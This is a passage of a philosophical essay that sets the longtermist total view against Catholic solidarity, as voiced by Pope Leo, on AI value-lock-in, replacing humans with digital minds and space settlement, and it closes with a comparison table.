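However, someone has to write the first version of an AI system's values, usually a small group. Leo's October address contains a workable test for when this is acceptable. He asks for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm. Directors would pass if they published their choices and could be overruled, but those who offer this bargain would fail because it is permanent. Associated Press' *Pope says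 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) treated Leo's call for international institutions as the main news of the address. Most of those institutions do not exist yet, so a government that faced the bargain tomorrow would get little help from them.

The Catholic position becomes harder to defend as the alternative gets worse. If refusing meant a 60% risk of extinction, many people would accept permanent rule by the directors. On its own, the idea of a shared inheritance gives the wrong guidance here, because people who live under permanent rulers have a complaint, while people who never exist do not. A Catholic can correct this with reasons against extinction drawn from Aquinas, but she then has to weigh two grave evils with no scale for comparing them.

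### Digital minds in our place

Developers might one day create conscious software that is happier than people and much more numerous. Imagine a choice between ten billion human beings at 50 and ten trillion digital minds at 80, with room for only one of the two populations:

Human beings: 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion

Digital minds: 10 trillion × 80 = 800 trillion

On the total view, the digital population is better by a factor of 1,600. Bostrom's 2003 estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, give an even larger ratio. He assumes ten trillion stars, each able to support ten billion biological people, or 10²³ in all. If people used the stars' energy to run computers instead, he calculates that the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, a million billion times as many.

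Bostrom points out that this result also follows if a good life consists of friendship, character and the appreciation of beauty rather than pleasure alone, as long as one adds up the good in different lives without giving later ones less weight.

It requires that the software can feel. But with the invented figures above, a defender of the total view who thought there was only a one in a thousand chance of this would still have to prefer replacing every human being with machines that almost certainly feel nothing, because the expected total for the digital minds would be 800 billion.

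In October, Leo quoted paragraph 99 of his encyclical, in which he says that so-called artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences" and do not feel joy or pain. If he is right, digital minds are not future people, and a world that contained only them would have no one to inherit it. Associated Press' *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026) reports that he wants AI to remain a tool for people and not displace or ultimately destroy them.

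He also told the scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". This is a sensible worry about liability. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, the bank should have to answer for it. But the worry has no bearing on whether software can suffer. The law protects dogs from torture without making them liable for anything, and it could protect software in the same way.

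The factual claim in paragraph 99 is harder to assess. The Breakthrough Journal reports that Olah told the Vatican researchers also find evidence of introspection in AI models, and that he asked for "ongoing discernment". Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in software, and Leo offers no evidence that would rule it out in every future system. For him the question does not depend only on experiments, because he bases humans' special place on their creation in the image of God.

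Catholics can reject the replacement even if he is mistaken about machine feelings. If a government removed the inhabitants of an island to settle ten times as many happier people there, the removal would be unjust to the islanders, even though the newcomers would have full human dignity. Similarly, if software were conscious, people ought to respect its interests, but that would not oblige them to let it replace them.

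This argument works less well if nobody is removed. Human beings might contentedly have fewer children each century until only the machines were left. A Catholic would then again have to appeal to the duty of the multitude to continue the species.

A longtermist can rightly reply that a strict choice between human beings and digital minds is unlikely, because there is room for both. On Bostrom's figures, leaving the Solar System to human beings would deprive digital minds of one star in ten trillion. But a defender of the total view would still be reluctant to give up that star, since using it for digital minds would create more welfare.

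### Settling the stars

The last choice is whether to spend 5% of the world's income for a century on settling other star systems while some people on Earth still lack clean water. Bostrom's article begins with the case for haste. If the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives that could have been worth living. But his figures also imply that safety matters far more than speed, so a defender of the total view would wait until the project was safe and then regard it as one of the best things people had ever done.

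No heir is owed the settlement of a distant planet, because if people never settle it, the billions who could have lived there will never exist to be deprived of a share. A Catholic may still admire the project, but she would object to paying for it with money that could bring people water. If settlers did go, their descendants would be heirs too, so the first to arrive could not claim the whole planet and would have to leave it fit for those who came after.

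Solidarity may seem to require too little here. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and the last generation on it would have no successors unless some people had already left. Aquinas's duty of the multitude could give Catholics a reason to prevent human extinction, but a few thriving settlements would fulfil that duty, so it gives no reason to prefer a trillion inhabited planets to ten.

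The total view has the opposite problem, because its conclusion depends on lives that nobody can foresee. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to cross such distances could surely provide decent conditions. It could, but people already leave a great deal of misery in place that they have the means to end. If the average settler's life were slightly worse than no life at all, multiplying by the same number of lives would make settlement the greatest disaster in history.

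### The verdicts compared

| Choice | Position | Verdict | Reason | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay AI ten years to cut risk from 5% to 4% | Total view | Delay | One point of risk outweighs millions of years | Reverses if other dangers are large enough |
| | Solidarity | Delay | The living may not gamble with what others share | No rule for how long the sick should wait |
| Spend $1 billion to cut risk by one in a billion | Total view | Spend, if the expected future is large enough | Tiny chance multiplied by a vast number of lives | Depends on a guess about population |
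| | Solidarity | Usually help the poor first | Urgent claims of people who will otherwise die | No rule for small probabilities |
| Let a few people fix an AI's values for good | Total view | Accept, if their values are good enough | Higher chance of survival | Nobody can measure the value of the resulting world |
| | Solidarity | Refuse | Later people could never change the values | No scale for comparing domination with extinction |
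| Replace people with happier digital minds | Total view | Replace, if the minds might be conscious | Much larger total | A very small chance of consciousness is enough |
| | Solidarity | Refuse | People may not be displaced, and Leo denies that machines are persons | No proof that software cannot feel |
| Settle space to multiply lives | Total view | Settle, once it is safe | Vast number of extra lives | Assumes those lives would be good |
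| | Solidarity | Optional | No one is owed a life on another planet | Little to say about humanity's far future |

### Limits that longtermists accept

Few longtermists would follow the total view through all five choices. The duty that Greaves and MacAskill defend does not require large sacrifices or override serious moral constraints. The finance minister therefore need not impoverish his country for one chance in a billion, and no one may kill human beings to make room for digital minds, however much total welfare that would create. A Catholic would reach the same practical conclusions.

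These limits concern what people must do, not which outcomes are better. Someone who accepts them can still believe that a world of digital minds would be far better than ours, and regret that morality forbids the quickest way of bringing it about. A Catholic would not share that regret, because she doesn't think the larger total makes the world better. This difference could matter in practice if such a world could be brought about peacefully and with little sacrifice, because then neither limit would apply.

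Bostrom similarly qualified his own conclusions in 2003, writing that ethical views which combine utilitarian and other elements might or might not support them, depending on what the other elements are. A longtermist who gives some weight to rights, or to the claims of people now alive, may therefore consistently reject several of the verdicts in the table.

In *The Precipice*, Ord warns that people who believe something immensely important is at stake can feel entitled to do whatever it takes, and he tells them never to give in to that temptation. He also proposes a Long Reflection, in which humanity, having first made itself safe, takes as long as it needs to think about what kind of future would be best. Anyone who accepts this proposal would turn down the directors' bargain and postpone both the digital minds and the distant planets. A Catholic could agree with nearly all of this, but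 Ord leaves the outcome of the reflection open. Humanity might still decide to hand the future over to machines, and Leo has already said that no such decision could be right.
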